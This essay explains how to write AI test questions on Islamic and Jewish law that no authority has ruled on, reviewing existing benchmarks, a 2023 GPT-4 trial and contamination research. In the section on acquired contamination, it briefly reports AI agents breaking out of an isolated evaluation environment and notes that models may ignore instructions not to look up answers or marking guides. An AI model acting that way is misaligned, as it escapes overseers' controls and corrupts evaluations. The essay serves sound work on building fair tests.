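# Writing AI test questions that no religious authority has yet ruled on

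## Religious rulings, unruled questions and why a test needs them

Islamic and Jewish law develop largely through answers to questions. A Muslim who is unsure what the law requires can ask a mufti, a qualified jurist, whose answer is called a fatwa. A Jew can ask a posek, a rabbi whose decisions on Jewish law (halakha) others accept, and whose written answer is called a responsum. Many people now ask AI language models the same questions, and researchers have begun to test the answers. These tests mostly use questions that scholars have already answered, so a model can score well by repeating an answer from the text it was trained on. An unruled question is one that no authority has publicly answered, so the model has no published ruling on it to repeat.

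In an invented example, a company sells 500 kilograms of protein flour for delivery to a named warehouse in six months, and the buyer pays in full today. The flour is made from edible fungus, and the company keeps forty strains, all already on the market. The contract fixes the protein content, fat content and grain size, but leaves the strain to the seller's software, which picks one on the day of production. Is the sale valid in the Hanafi school of Islamic law? This is only a candidate for an unruled question until somebody has searched for a ruling and found none.

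A model could copy a good part of the answer. Sale with payment now and delivery later is an old contract called salam. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a test of Islamic legal knowledge, takes a list of its conditions from the manual of the Hanafi jurist al-Quduri, who died in 1037: the type, variety, description and quantity of the goods must be known, as must the due date and the price. Another Hanafi work in the same test treats the sale of "one of two garments" as invalid, for a reason connected with the dispute it invites. The model would have to work out for itself whether a strain of fungus is a "variety" in the sense the condition intends. Perhaps the measured profile already serves the purpose for which jurists wanted the variety named, since a buyer who receives exactly the grade he ordered has little to dispute. But if the strains taste different and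 the contract doesn't mention taste, the flour sale may invite the same kind of dispute as the garment sale.

### From an old ruling to a new case

A fatwa may come from a single mufti or from an institution such as the International Islamic Fiqh Academy or Egypt's Dar al-Ifta. Unlike a judge's verdict, it normally cannot be enforced, and people follow it because they trust the scholar. Responsa, which rabbis have written for more than a thousand years, work in much the same way, and later rabbis cite the collected volumes as precedent.

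A school is a tradition of legal method and accepted rulings within a religion. Sunni Islam has four main ones, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and Shia Islam has its own. Jewish law has no exact equivalent, but Ashkenazic and Sephardic communities follow different rulings on many points, so a test can treat each as a school. A test question has to name the school, because schools disagree about method as well as results. Omran, Hassan and Hassan (2026), in *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law*, write that the Hanafis build rulings around analogy but leave room for custom, while the Malikis give great weight to local custom and public interest. Shafi'i jurists accept an analogy only when valid texts make its basis clear, and Hanbalis use analogy only when the texts give no guidance.

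This kind of analogy is called qiyas in Arabic. The jurist starts from a case with a known ruling and looks for its operative feature ('illa), the fact that the ruling depends on. If the new case has the same feature, the same ruling applies. In the flour example, the known case is the sale of one of two garments, and the operative feature is presumably an uncertainty that leads to dispute. The jurist then has to decide whether a contract that fixes the grade but not the strain contains that uncertainty.

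Halakhic comparison of cases works similarly, and an old example shows where it gets hard. A little forbidden food that falls into a lot of permitted food often loses its separate status, so people may eat the mixture. An egg laid on a festival, which is forbidden that day and permitted afterwards, is an exception and keeps its status in the mixture. *LLM Semicha, Part I*, an undated blog post that puts an exam question on this subject to AI models, mentions two medieval explanations. Rashi's is that the food will become permitted later. The Ran's is that the forbidden and permitted items are too similar to each other. If the food would spoil before the festival ends, Rashi's reason is much weaker, since waiting no longer helps, while the Ran's may still apply. A rabbi therefore has to decide which resemblance matters before he can compare the new case with the old one.

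Only some qualified jurists may rule on new questions. Omran and colleagues describe a six-level ranking by the modern jurist Wahba al-Zuhayli, in which the "restricted jurist" extends the logic of his school to matters it has not addressed, while the "jurist of fatwa" applies existing rulings and develops no new analogies. A test made of published rulings can show, at best, that a model does the work of a jurist of fatwa, so testing whether it can do the work of a restricted jurist requires unruled questions.

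Islamic law calls newly arisen cases nawazil and has a literature on them. The best-known example is probably *al-Mi'yar al-Mu'rib* by the Maliki jurist al-Wansharisi, who died in 1508. A case usually enters a nawazil collection because a jurist has answered it, so the collections are useful for learning how jurists handle new cases but are a poor source of unruled questions for a test.

### What makes a question unruled

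A test builder can show that no authority on a stated list has publicly answered a question in stated languages by a stated date. Nobody can show the same for every scholar everywhere. For the flour question, a hypothetical scope might cover the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, Dar al-Ifta in Egypt, Turkey's Diyanet and the fatwa office of the Deoband seminary in India, in Arabic, English, Turkish and Urdu, up to 1 October 2026.

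Each part of the scope affects how useful the claim is. Suppose a mufti in Lahore answered the flour question last spring, in Urdu, on his own website. He is not on the list, so the question still counts as unruled, although his answer may well be in a model's training data. A builder worried about that can widen the list to all Urdu fatwa sites, but the search will take much longer. Leaving out Urdu and Turkish would make the claim nearly worthless for a Hanafi question, because so many Hanafis live in South Asia and Turkey. The word "publicly" also matters, because a rabbi may have settled a question by telephone years ago. No search will find that ruling, but it is unlikely to be in a model's training data either.

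Most unruled questions have near precedents, which are published rulings on similar cases that don't settle the question asked. The amount a question tests depends on how much it differs from these precedents, so it helps to distinguish three degrees of novelty.

In the mildest cases, the facts are new but the rule is settled. *IslamicLegalBench* contains one such question, which involves applying the rule against selling what one does not own to a car that the seller intends to buy next week. The car is modern, but the rule easily applies to it.

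A question matters more when its facts are new and settled rules support different answers. The flour question is one of these if traders treat any two lots of the same grade as interchangeable. The condition that the variety be known then counts against the sale, but the weight Hanafis give to custom counts in favor of it, and the jurist has to say which takes precedence and why.

The most demanding cases seem to need a new principle. For example, if two men's brains were linked so closely that each formed the other's intentions, would they count as one or two towards the ten that Jewish public prayer requires? Even here, the question writer may have missed existing law that applies, because jurists are good at finding old material for strange cases (the Talmud already discusses a man with two heads). These questions are also the hardest to mark. Conflicts between settled rules are probably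 best for most tests, because there is enough law to judge an answer against but no single rule that determines it.

### What existing tests contain

Three recent tests show how far current practice is from this. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on inheritance law. *IslamicLegalBench* covers several areas of law across seven schools. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on the Quran, reports about the Prophet (hadith) and Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh).

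| Test | Size | Source of the legal answers | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchekif and colleagues | 1,000 multiple-choice questions | Fatwas on the website IslamWeb | 93.4% (o3) |
| Elmahjub and colleagues | 718 items | 38 legal texts | 67.65% (GPT-5) |
| Abdelaal and colleagues | 10,013 multiple-choice questions, 4,000 on fiqh | One encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools | 93.8% overall, 89.1% on fiqh (Gemini 3 Flash) |

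FiqhQA, an earlier set of 960 questions, also takes its material from an encyclopedia.

Inheritance law is the clearest case of fixed rules. Some heirs, such as a wife or a mother, have a prescribed fraction, and others, such as sons, share whatever is left. Sometimes the prescribed fractions add up to more than the estate. Bouchekif and colleagues give the example of a man who leaves a father (1/6), a mother (1/6), a wife (1/8) and four daughters (2/3 between them). In twenty-fourths, that is 4 + 4 + 3 + 16 = 27 parts. Jurists then divide the estate into 27 parts instead of 24, and the wife's share falls from 1/8 to 3/27, or 1/9. Anyone can make up a family that no mufti has been asked about, but a short program can still work out the shares by applying the existing rules.

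It is unclear whether o3 calculated its answers or remembered them. The questions come from fatwas that Bouchekif and colleagues presume were in the models' training text, but four of the seven models still scored below 50%, so exposure alone can't explain the results. o3's score fell only slightly, from 94.4% on the easy half to 92.4% on the hard half, which is consistent with either good calculation or good memory. A correct answer can also come with a faulty argument. When the researchers read the justifications for a sample of 40 correct answers, they found basic errors in 27.5% of ALLaM's, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of LLaMA's, including one that cited a saying of the Prophet that does not exist. Gemini's justifications were sound.

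*IslamicLegalBench* comes closer to the target, since its hardest tier includes a task called "analogical application to novel facts". That task has 12 of the 718 items, while about 71% belong to the easiest tier, which covers such things as who wrote a given book. Twelve items are too few to support a conclusion. The published percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 10 right when given only the questions and 7 when the prompt also included worked examples, while GPT-5 went from 9 to 6.

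On the same test, without worked examples, GPT-5 correctly explained the reason behind a ruling 82.5% of the time, but scored only 44.1% when it had to list a ruling's exact conditions. Elmahjub and colleagues take this to mean that models argue fluently from general principles without knowing the texts. They may be right, but the higher figure could also reflect recall of more familiar material, since textbooks on Islamic finance repeatedly explain why jurists forbid interest and excessive uncertainty. Omran and colleagues cite this benchmark as evidence that models are weak at identifying the operative feature and at analogy. That description fits the small Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 28.6% on reasons, much better than it fits GPT-5.

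The fiqh questions in *IslamicMMLU* have a similar problem, although some are labelled "multi-hop reasoning". One of these asks for the Shafi'i exception to the dislike of writing on graves. The answer (a scholar's grave) is a published ruling, so a model can recall it without any reasoning. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models were trained on the source texts. They argue that the fiqh questions are unlikely to appear word for word in training data, and that the wide spread of scores counts against simple memorisation. But a model could still recall a ruling when the question is worded differently from the source, and scores would also spread widely if some models had retained more of the text than others.

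The evidence on the Jewish side is thinner. *LLM Semicha, Part I* reports results on one part of one question from an Israeli Rabbinate ordination exam whose answers are public. The three models, all now old, scored 3, 0 and 0 out of 10. Two of them had internet search switched on, so models evidently don't always find or use a published answer. One question is too small a sample to support a stronger conclusion.

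All these figures come from models available by March 2026, and later models may well do better. *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025) reports 92.7% on the inheritance data for a majority vote of three models from the same period. *MAWARITH* (2026), a new set of 12,500 inheritance cases, also gives marks for intermediate steps. A commercial model scored about 90% on it, and every open-source model scored below 50%. *IslamicMMLU* has a public leaderboard that accepts new models, which is the first place to check whether 93.8% is still the best score.

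Even a high score on published questions would not show whether a model can derive rulings or only remembers them. In an invented example, model A remembers the rulings on 90 of 100 published questions and can't derive any. Model B remembers 30 and correctly derives 60 of the other 70. Both score 90%. On 100 unruled questions of similar difficulty, A could only guess, while B would get about 86 right if it kept deriving rulings correctly at the same rate.

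It is hard to say what counts as a right answer in that last comparison. In the three tests, the question and its answer key both come from the same fatwa, legal text or encyclopedia. A question without a ruling has no published answer for a model to copy, but it also leaves the test builder without an answer key. *IslamicMMLU* includes 800 questions with four correct options, one for each Sunni school, but every option is still a published ruling. The flour question has no ruling to compare an answer with. Two competent Hanafi muftis could disagree about it, and an examiner who marked one of them wrong would in effect be issuing a fatwa.

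## An early trial: the priestly blessing question put to ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023 Michael Broyde asked ChatGPT whether a kohen, a man of priestly descent, may give the priestly blessing in synagogue if he is married to another man. Broyde is a law professor at Emory University and a former director of the Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court. He had found almost nothing in print on the question, and he supplied the answer key himself in an article he was then writing, which concludes that Jewish law permits the blessing. *AI and Jewish Law* (Broyde 2025) prints the model's answers in full with his comments.

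Broyde wanted a question whose answer the model could not look up. He compares this to a chess variant in which bishops and knights swap starting squares. He says he does much better against a computer at this variant than at ordinary chess, because the computer has no database of past games to use.

### The law behind the question

Under the *Shulchan Aruch*, the sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, a kohen's sins generally do not stop him from giving the blessing. Blessing the people is his duty, and the blessing comes from God, whatever the kohen's character. There are exceptions for killing, idol worship, and breaking rules that bind only priests, such as the ban on marrying a divorced woman. Authorities disagree about a kohen who openly breaks the Sabbath.

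In *May a Kohen in a Same-Sex Relationship Duchen?*, an English draft of the article ("duchen" is Yiddish for giving the blessing), Broyde (2023) argues that the general rule covers a same-sex marriage because the ban on sex between men applies to every Jewish man. The answer therefore depends on whether the sin breaks a rule that binds only priests. Broyde adds that a local rabbi might still ask the man not to take part, as a temporary measure to protect observance (migdar milta).

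As Broyde sets it out, the argument for excluding the kohen combines two older opinions. Moshe Feinstein, a leading twentieth-century American authority, wrote that men have no natural desire for sex with men and do it only to rebel against God. The *Peri Megadim*, an eighteenth-century commentary, treats a Jew who commits even one sin out of defiance as a gentile when counting a prayer quorum. Broyde rejects Feinstein's premise as contrary to the scientific evidence and writes that most authorities do not follow the *Peri Megadim*.

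### Five answers from GPT-4

Broyde used GPT-4, now long out of date, through a paid ChatGPT subscription. GPT-4 is a large language model, which means that its developers adjusted an enormous number of numerical parameters until it predicted text well. Aspaqlaria's *PoseiqGPT?* (2023), a programmer's open letter to Broyde, explains that adding texts to a conversation leaves these parameters unchanged, and that the whole conversation so far goes back into the model each time it writes a reply. The programmer concludes that such texts give a model the "what" of halakha but not the "how", which only training can provide. This contrast is probably too sharp, since passages from legal codes also show how their authors tell one kind of sin from another, and a model can imitate this within a conversation.

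Broyde entered the rabbinic texts that his article quotes, one at a time and in Hebrew, and asked the model to translate each for halakhic scholars. He skipped passages of under 20 words. He then asked whether a priest in a same-sex marriage could give the blessing, and made four more requests after that. Broyde's draft of 30 May 2023 has the same prompts, so he had run the experiment by then.

| What Broyde asked for | What the model relied on | Its conclusion |
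|---|---|---|
| About 500 words | Four named halakhic works; the blessing depends on God's mercy, not the kohen's merit | He may "technically" be allowed to bless |
| The same answer, regenerated | The ban on same-sex relations applies to all Jewish men, not only priests | Leans towards allowing it, but a rabbi must decide |
| A "more complex analysis" | Feeling in the community; a distinction between homosexual acts and orientation | No definite answer |
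| About 2,500 words | Desecration of God's name; the possibility of repentance; no named rabbinic work | Many authorities would probably exclude him |
| About 1,000 words giving the strongest case against | The gravity and publicity of the sin; how the public would see it | Strong reasons to exclude him |

None of the texts mentions same-sex marriage, so the model had to work out how they applied. It came closest in the regenerated answer, which Broyde thinks is the best of the five. That answer stated that even sexual sins do not bar a kohen from giving the blessing, that sins specific to the priesthood can, and that the ban on same-sex relations is not specific to priests. Broyde's conclusion follows from those three statements, but the model called the matter uncertain and advised the reader to consult a rabbi. Broyde concedes in a footnote that the answer missed the central point.

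The inference was also short. Once the general rule and the exception are stated, the only remaining step is to decide which one covers the case. The question therefore applies a settled rule to new facts, which is the mildest degree of novelty. Broyde makes a similar point in his conclusion, where he contrasts questions like this one, whose answers rabbis have already developed or can derive from existing sources, with questions on which there is no literature.

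Broyde was particularly struck by the model's use of marit ayin, a concept from outside the texts that roughly means avoiding acts that look wrong to an onlooker. In the contrary case, the model argued that letting the man bless would suggest that halakha approves of his marriage. The Talmudic idea is narrower and mainly concerns permitted acts that an outsider would take for forbidden ones. Broyde points out that the model used the term loosely, almost as people in the community sometimes do, and he sees "aspects of reasoning" in this. It seems at least as likely that the model picked up the loose usage from its training text.

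An anonymous reviewer of the paper thought so too, and suggested a Reddit thread and a 2014 blog post on the *Times of Israel* site as possible sources. The blog post was written well before September 2021, the knowledge cutoff the model gave. Broyde says only that the thread is more than two years old, so it could be from before or after the cutoff. He replies that, wherever the concept came from, nobody had applied it to this case before. That may be true, but applying a familiar worry about appearances to a public ceremony is not a big step.

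He also says the model must have derived the distinction between homosexual acts and orientation on its own, because the texts do not contain it. But the model's answer attributed the distinction to "some modern halachic authorities", without naming any.

The contrary case also has two faults that Broyde does not discuss. First, the model cited page 32a of the Talmudic tractate Berachot for the claim that various sins disqualify a kohen. The relevant passage is on 32b and concerns a kohen who has killed someone, which is why Gray Matter III's *Israeli War Veterans and Nesi'at Kapayim* starts from it when discussing former soldiers. Second, the model left out Feinstein and the *Peri Megadim*. If Broyde's article already quoted them in May 2023, the model had access to the main strict argument but argued from public perception instead.

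### The same question without the texts

Paul Wolpe, a colleague of Broyde's at Emory, then tried the question from his own account. He first asked ChatGPT whether it kept texts that other users had entered, and it answered no. A model's account of how its operator handles data is weak evidence, although Aspaqlaria also says that ChatGPT does not store users' prompts. Wolpe then asked for 500 words on the question, in nearly the same wording, without supplying any texts.

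The model cited no rabbinic work this time. It listed ritual purity as a key condition for giving the blessing, and wrote that traditional readers might exclude the man while progressive ones might include him. It did not distinguish sins specific to the priesthood from other sins, and Broyde decides the case on that distinction. He calls the answer "almost worthless as a matter of Jewish law".

The fairest comparison for Wolpe's answer is Broyde's first 500-word answer, in which the model named four works, gave the rule with some exceptions and reached a conclusion. The texts Broyde supplied are the obvious explanation for the large difference, but Wolpe reported only one answer, and Broyde's answers varied a good deal even with the texts. In the 2,500-word essay, the model named none of the supplied works, wrote less than half the length he asked for, and leaned towards excluding the man.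 That essay looks more like Wolpe's answer than like Broyde's first one. Perhaps the early passages no longer fit by then, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but Broyde doesn't give the lengths needed to check this.

Even if the difference held up over many runs, it would be unclear how much of the work the model had done, because Broyde had picked the texts. His friend Steven Weiner raised this objection before Wolpe's trial. A large part of an expert's work is finding the few sources that matter among the vast number on the blessing and on homosexuality. With those in hand, Weiner argued, the task is more like reading comprehension. In an essay for the online magazine *Canopy Forum*, Broyde accepts the point but replies that the model also analysed the texts and added to them. Wolpe's result seems to support Weiner, since the model did not find the relevant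 law when nobody gave it the texts.

### How Broyde marked the answers

Broyde marked the answers himself, knowing which had come with texts, and he reports no marking standard written in advance. He compares the job to grading law school exams and admits it is "somewhat subjective". He also judged the answers against a conclusion he had reached in his own article.

Broyde also put the question to RavGPT, a site that claimed to specialise in halakha. It answered that the man may not bless, because a kohen must observe special restrictions on marriage. Broyde calls this "plainly wrong" and cites his own article as the reason. RavGPT's reasoning deserves a low mark, because it treated a same-sex marriage as a breach of the priestly marriage rules without explaining why. Its conclusion is harder to dismiss, since at least one rabbi who had considered the case also thought the man should not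 take part.

### Was the question new?

In October 2023 Broyde wrote that, as far as he could determine, nothing published on the question was available online. The journal version refers to "virtually no prior works". But a footnote in Broyde's draft ruling lists several earlier opinions. The scholar Marc Shapiro, who had read a draft, sent him a responsum by Rabbi Harel on what Broyde calls "this exact issue". Harel told the man who had asked him that it would be better to leave the room before the blessing. He also quoted Shmuel David, the chief rabbi of Afula in Israel, as permitting it.

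The same footnote cites a web page giving Rabbi Ratzon Arusi's view and a responsum by Yisrael Pesach Feinhandler published in the Jewish year 5779 (2018–19). Feinhandler held that a man in a same-sex relationship may give the blessing as a matter of law, but opposed it in practice as a desecration of God's name. Elsewhere Broyde reports that in a conversation on 19 May 2023, Rabbi Mordechai Willig said that, leaving protective measures aside, he thought such a man could give the blessing, an opinion no search could have found at the time.

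So religious authorities had already ruled on the question by 2023, unless the list of authorities left out Harel, David, Arusi and Feinhandler. It is less clear whether their rulings helped the model. Broyde did not give it the passages in that footnote, so it could not have learned of the rulings from them. Its training data might have included the Arusi page, but is less likely to have included a responsum in an obscure printed volume. Wolpe's answer shows no sign of these opinions, which is some evidence that GPT-4 had not learned them or at least did not readily recall them.

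Broyde published his ruling in the Israeli journal *Tehumin* in 2024, and the English draft, the *Canopy Forum* essays and the paper on the experiment are all online. The training data of a model built today may therefore include the ruling, the argument for it, GPT-4's five answers and Broyde's opinion of each. The question can no longer be used as one without a ruling, whatever its status was in 2023.

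Broyde writes in the journal version that a follow-up on newer developments would be valuable. He and Whittney Barth, a colleague at Emory, have convened an international working group on law, religion and AI, according to *AI and Jewish Law*, an Interactions podcast episode about the experiment. Testing the same ability fairly in a later model would require a new question.

A stricter version of the 2023 trial would have recorded:

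- the exact model version, the date of each run and whether web search was on (Broyde gives only "ChatGPT 4.0" and the type of subscription);
- every text in the order he entered it, with its length, and any relevant texts he left out;
- the authorities, languages and closing date of the search for earlier rulings, with the opinions of Harel, David, Arusi and Feinhandler listed as finds;
- a marking standard written before the first run, which might give credit for asking whether the sin is specific to priests, whichever way the answer came out;
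- several answers to identical wording, with and without the texts, and marks from a second rabbi who did not know which were which.

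## How a published answer reaches a model

Keeping a test question private stops a model from learning that question in training, but the model can still learn the ruling that answers it. A model that has learned the ruling from a fatwa site, a translated collection of responsa or a textbook can answer the question without having seen it before. This is one form of contamination, which means any route by which a model reaches the answer other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

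Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types by the safeguard that each one defeats. They first separate information that arrives during the test from information that arrives in training. They then divide the training cases by whether the information is about the question, the source used to write it, the event that later settled it, or only the general kind of question.

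| Type | Invented example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A rabbi posts the test question on a forum, and the thread enters the training data | Keep the question private |
| Derivative | The writer adapted the question from a responsum that is in the training data | Track the sources, and write questions that no single source answers |
| Temporal | A council rules on the question in March, and the model's training data runs to June | Use questions still open at the model's knowledge cutoff |
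| Distributional | The question asks whether Muslims may eat a new food, as many published fatwas do | Vary the questions without changing what they test, or generate new ones |
| Acquired | The model searches the web during the test and finds a mufti's answer | Cut off the network, clear answers from the test computer and read the logs |

### The five types in practice

Direct contamination includes paraphrases and translations of the question. Angulo and colleagues count an exposure as direct if keeping the question private would have prevented it. A Hebrew translation of a leaked English question is therefore direct contamination, while the responsum that the question came from is derivative. Running a test can also leak it. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. A builder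 who pastes the flour question into a chatbot to test it may have exposed it, depending on what the developer does with users' conversations.

Derivative contamination is common in expert fields, because somebody usually has to document the right answer publicly before a test can use it. The three Islamic tests described earlier are all exposed to it. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model tests, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) advise test builders to check whether their source materials, or similar texts, are in common training collections. For religious law they often will be, so a more useful safeguard is to write questions that need several sources. The flour question, for example, needs the conditions for salam from one source and the weight that Hanafis give to custom from another.

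The temporal type depends on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers report this date themselves, outsiders can't verify it, and later rounds of training may add newer material. Angulo and colleagues' disclosure form accepts "unknown" as an entry for each type, and here that would often be the honest entry. In their definition of the temporal type, an event settles the question after it is written. A ruling that already existed when the question was written but that the builder missed, like Feinhandler's on the priestly blessing, doesn't fit neatly into any of the five types. In both cases, the remedy is for the builder to establish that the question was open at the cutoff.

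Acquired contamination can happen without the web. A model can read the marking guide for the flour question if the guide is in a folder it can open. In extreme cases a model may break out of its isolated environment, as OpenAI's agents did in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Telling the model not to look things up isn't a safeguard, because it may not follow the instruction. Acquired contamination happens during individual runs, so a builder can't certify a test as permanently free of it. Whoever publishes a score has to record whether the model had web access and who checked the logs.

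This taxonomy is new, and people do not yet apply it consistently. Two outside coders used it to classify what published evaluations disclosed about contamination. Their agreement on individual items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the figures are low because hardly any document mentioned the type, which makes the statistic unstable, but the coders also disagreed about when the acquired type applied. None of the 38 documents in the final count dealt with all five types. For a religious-law test, the taxonomy is probably most useful as a reminder to record what the builder did about each type.

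Distributional contamination is the hardest kind to notice because nothing about the particular question has leaked. A model trained on many fatwas about new foods can reproduce their usual reasoning, which is to check where the ingredients come from, consider whether processing has changed them, and permit the food if nothing forbidden turns up. The model can do this for a newly invented food and still miss the one fact that should change the answer.

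Angulo and colleagues recommend that the tester choose a set of variations before scoring, such as new names or irrelevant extra details, and report the scores on both the original and the varied questions. If the score drops by more than chance would explain, that is evidence, though not proof, that the model relied on the pattern.

### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how often training data contains reworded test questions and how this affects scores. They call a training passage a semantic duplicate if it is worded differently from a test question but teaches enough to solve it. Soft contamination is training on such passages. They studied programming problems and puzzles, so the results apply to religious law only by analogy.

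They chose Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. They took a random 1% of the data from its main training stage and all of the smaller datasets that its developers later used to turn it into an assistant, about 260 gigabytes of text altogether. They converted each passage and each test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The questions came from four tests: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competition programming), MuSR (murder mysteries) and ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles).

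For each programming problem, the researchers took 100 close matches from each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, judged whether each match was a duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it flagged. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. The duplicate counts are therefore more likely too low than too high.

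Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. Developers' usual filters, which mostly look for matching strings of words, would have caught few of them. Combined, all the methods the researchers tried removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. In the embedding search, only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so reading only the top result would have missed most of them. The researchers found no duplicates of the MuSR mysteries, but one of the later training datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

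To measure the effect on scores, they split the 250 mysteries in half and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Each mystery has an underlying tree of clues, and the rewritten versions told new stories using the same tree or a slightly altered one. Accuracy on the other half, which was not in this training in any form, rose from 66.0% to between 86% and 88%. None of the passages in the data that most resembled the mysteries was a duplicate, and training on those passages barely changed accuracy.

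The effect was smaller or absent elsewhere. Accuracy on the untouched half of MBPP rose from 46.4% to 53.6%, and the score on a different programming test also rose, so in that case the model may have learned something more widely useful. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help, and one combination of changes lowered the score by more than eight points.

A second experiment used a rate of duplication meant to be realistic. The researchers estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four rewritten versions of each of 125 mysteries. Other runs used four exact copies of each mystery instead. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

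| Model | Ordinary data only | With rewritten mysteries | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The gain from rewritten mysteries is 10 to 11 points in all three models. The Olmo result is the least certain, because there was no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the score of the model trained on ordinary data fell.

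It is less clear that the amount of duplication was realistic. Each mystery had only 4 duplicates in 10,000 training examples, but murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set, and the researchers found none in the ordinary data. The models may simply have learned how to solve this kind of puzzle. Training on entirely new mysteries instead of the rewritten ones would have helped test this, but the study doesn't report such a run.

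The estimate of 4 in 10,000 is also uncertain. An appendix mentions only tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP problem among roughly 350 million texts. That may include only the duplicates found among the matches the judge read, but if it is close to the true total, the natural rate is far lower.

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They searched only a small sample of the main training data, and the data of large commercial models may contain more duplicates, especially where developers deliberately generate rephrasings. The claim that the MuSR gains were shallow rests on a second detective test where the score didn't change, but Olmo 3 scored only 28% on that test, and guessing would score about 24%. The models were also small, and larger ones may respond differently.

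The result for the untouched half matters most to someone writing religious-law questions. The added training data contained no duplicates of those mysteries, yet training on others of the same kind still raised the score. This looks like the distributional type, and keeping the questions private would not have prevented it.

Some of what these researchers call contamination is close to what jurists call analogy, which complicates the comparison with law. In 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicates and 42.9% of the MBPP duplicates that they classified, the training passage posed a different problem that the same method solves. A mufti who rules on the flour sale by comparing it with the sale of one of two garments also applies an old solution to new facts.

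Angulo and colleagues' definition can separate the two, since prior knowledge is contamination only if it lets a model bypass the ability that the test is meant to measure. If that ability is finding the operative feature of an old ruling and deciding whether a new case shares it, then the model ought to know the garment ruling. But if a published fatwa had already made the comparison for a seller who leaves the variety of wheat open, the model could bypass that ability by just replacing wheat with fungus.

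### Rulings in translation

A fatwa issued in Arabic may reappear in Urdu, Turkish or English as a full translation, a summary in a sermon or a reply on a forum. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that paraphrases, discussions and synthetic variants can survive when developers delete exact copies of test questions. A translation is even harder to catch this way because it may share no words with the original.

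Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, tested whether what a model learns in one language helps it in another. They trained four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then gave them the English originals. They compared versions of each model that had seen none, 10%, 50% or all of the translated questions. All four models answered more accurately the more translated questions they had seen.

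| Model | No Arabic questions | All Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Two common checks for contamination, run on the English text, mostly failed to detect the exposure.

These gains may overstate what the translated answers contributed. The researchers added the Arabic questions to the English training set, so the models that saw more of them also had more practice at multiple-choice questions. A comparison with Arabic questions from outside the test would have separated the effect of practice from that of seeing the answers. Gemma also started below the 25% expected from guessing and ended only just above it. Results were mixed on a second test, in which the model finds the answer in a given passage, and Mistral's score fell sharply. Abbas and colleagues describe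 the experiment as a stand-in for real leakage, since they deliberately trained the models on the test questions.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), however, cites a 2024 finding that models exposed to a test in English score too high on its translations. Exposure to a ruling in one language could plausibly inflate scores in another too, although none of these experiments used legal texts. Spiesberger and colleagues found few duplicates in another human language (1.6% for CodeForces and 1.0% for MBPP), but such duplicates may be more common for rulings, since programmers write mostly in English and religious authorities do not.

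Translations fall under the same five types. A translated test question is still direct contamination, and a translation of the responsum it came from is still derivative. But translation makes contamination easier for the builder to miss. Suppose a Turkish mufti has answered the flour question under the heading "selem", the Turkish form of salam, and an English summary of his answer calls the contract a "forward sale". A builder who searches only for "salam" will find neither page, though a model may have learned from both. The builder should therefore search in the languages in which authorities publish on the subject, whatever language the test is in.

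### What an unruled question removes

Of the kinds of contamination, using unruled questions is most effective against the temporal kind. If the authorities covered by the search haven't ruled on a question by the model's cutoff, the training data contains no ruling from them. The training data of a model with a later cutoff may contain one.

For some questions of the derivative type, no source settles the answer, but near precedents remain in the training data and a model may repeat one of them. Whether this inflates the score depends on how the question differs from the precedent. Suppose a writer takes a published responsum and changes one fact. If the change reverses the ruling, a model that repeats the old answer gets the question wrong, and the test has worked. If the change doesn't affect the ruling, the same model gets full marks for recalling the old answer.

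Even if the builder's last search found no ruling, a model with web access can find near precedents, a newer ruling, or the builder's marking guide, if that is online, during the test. The marking guide matters for the direct type as well. Posting an unruled question on a forum does less harm than posting one with a known answer, but the replies may contain the arguments the examiner hopes to see. The builder still has to keep both the question and the guide private.

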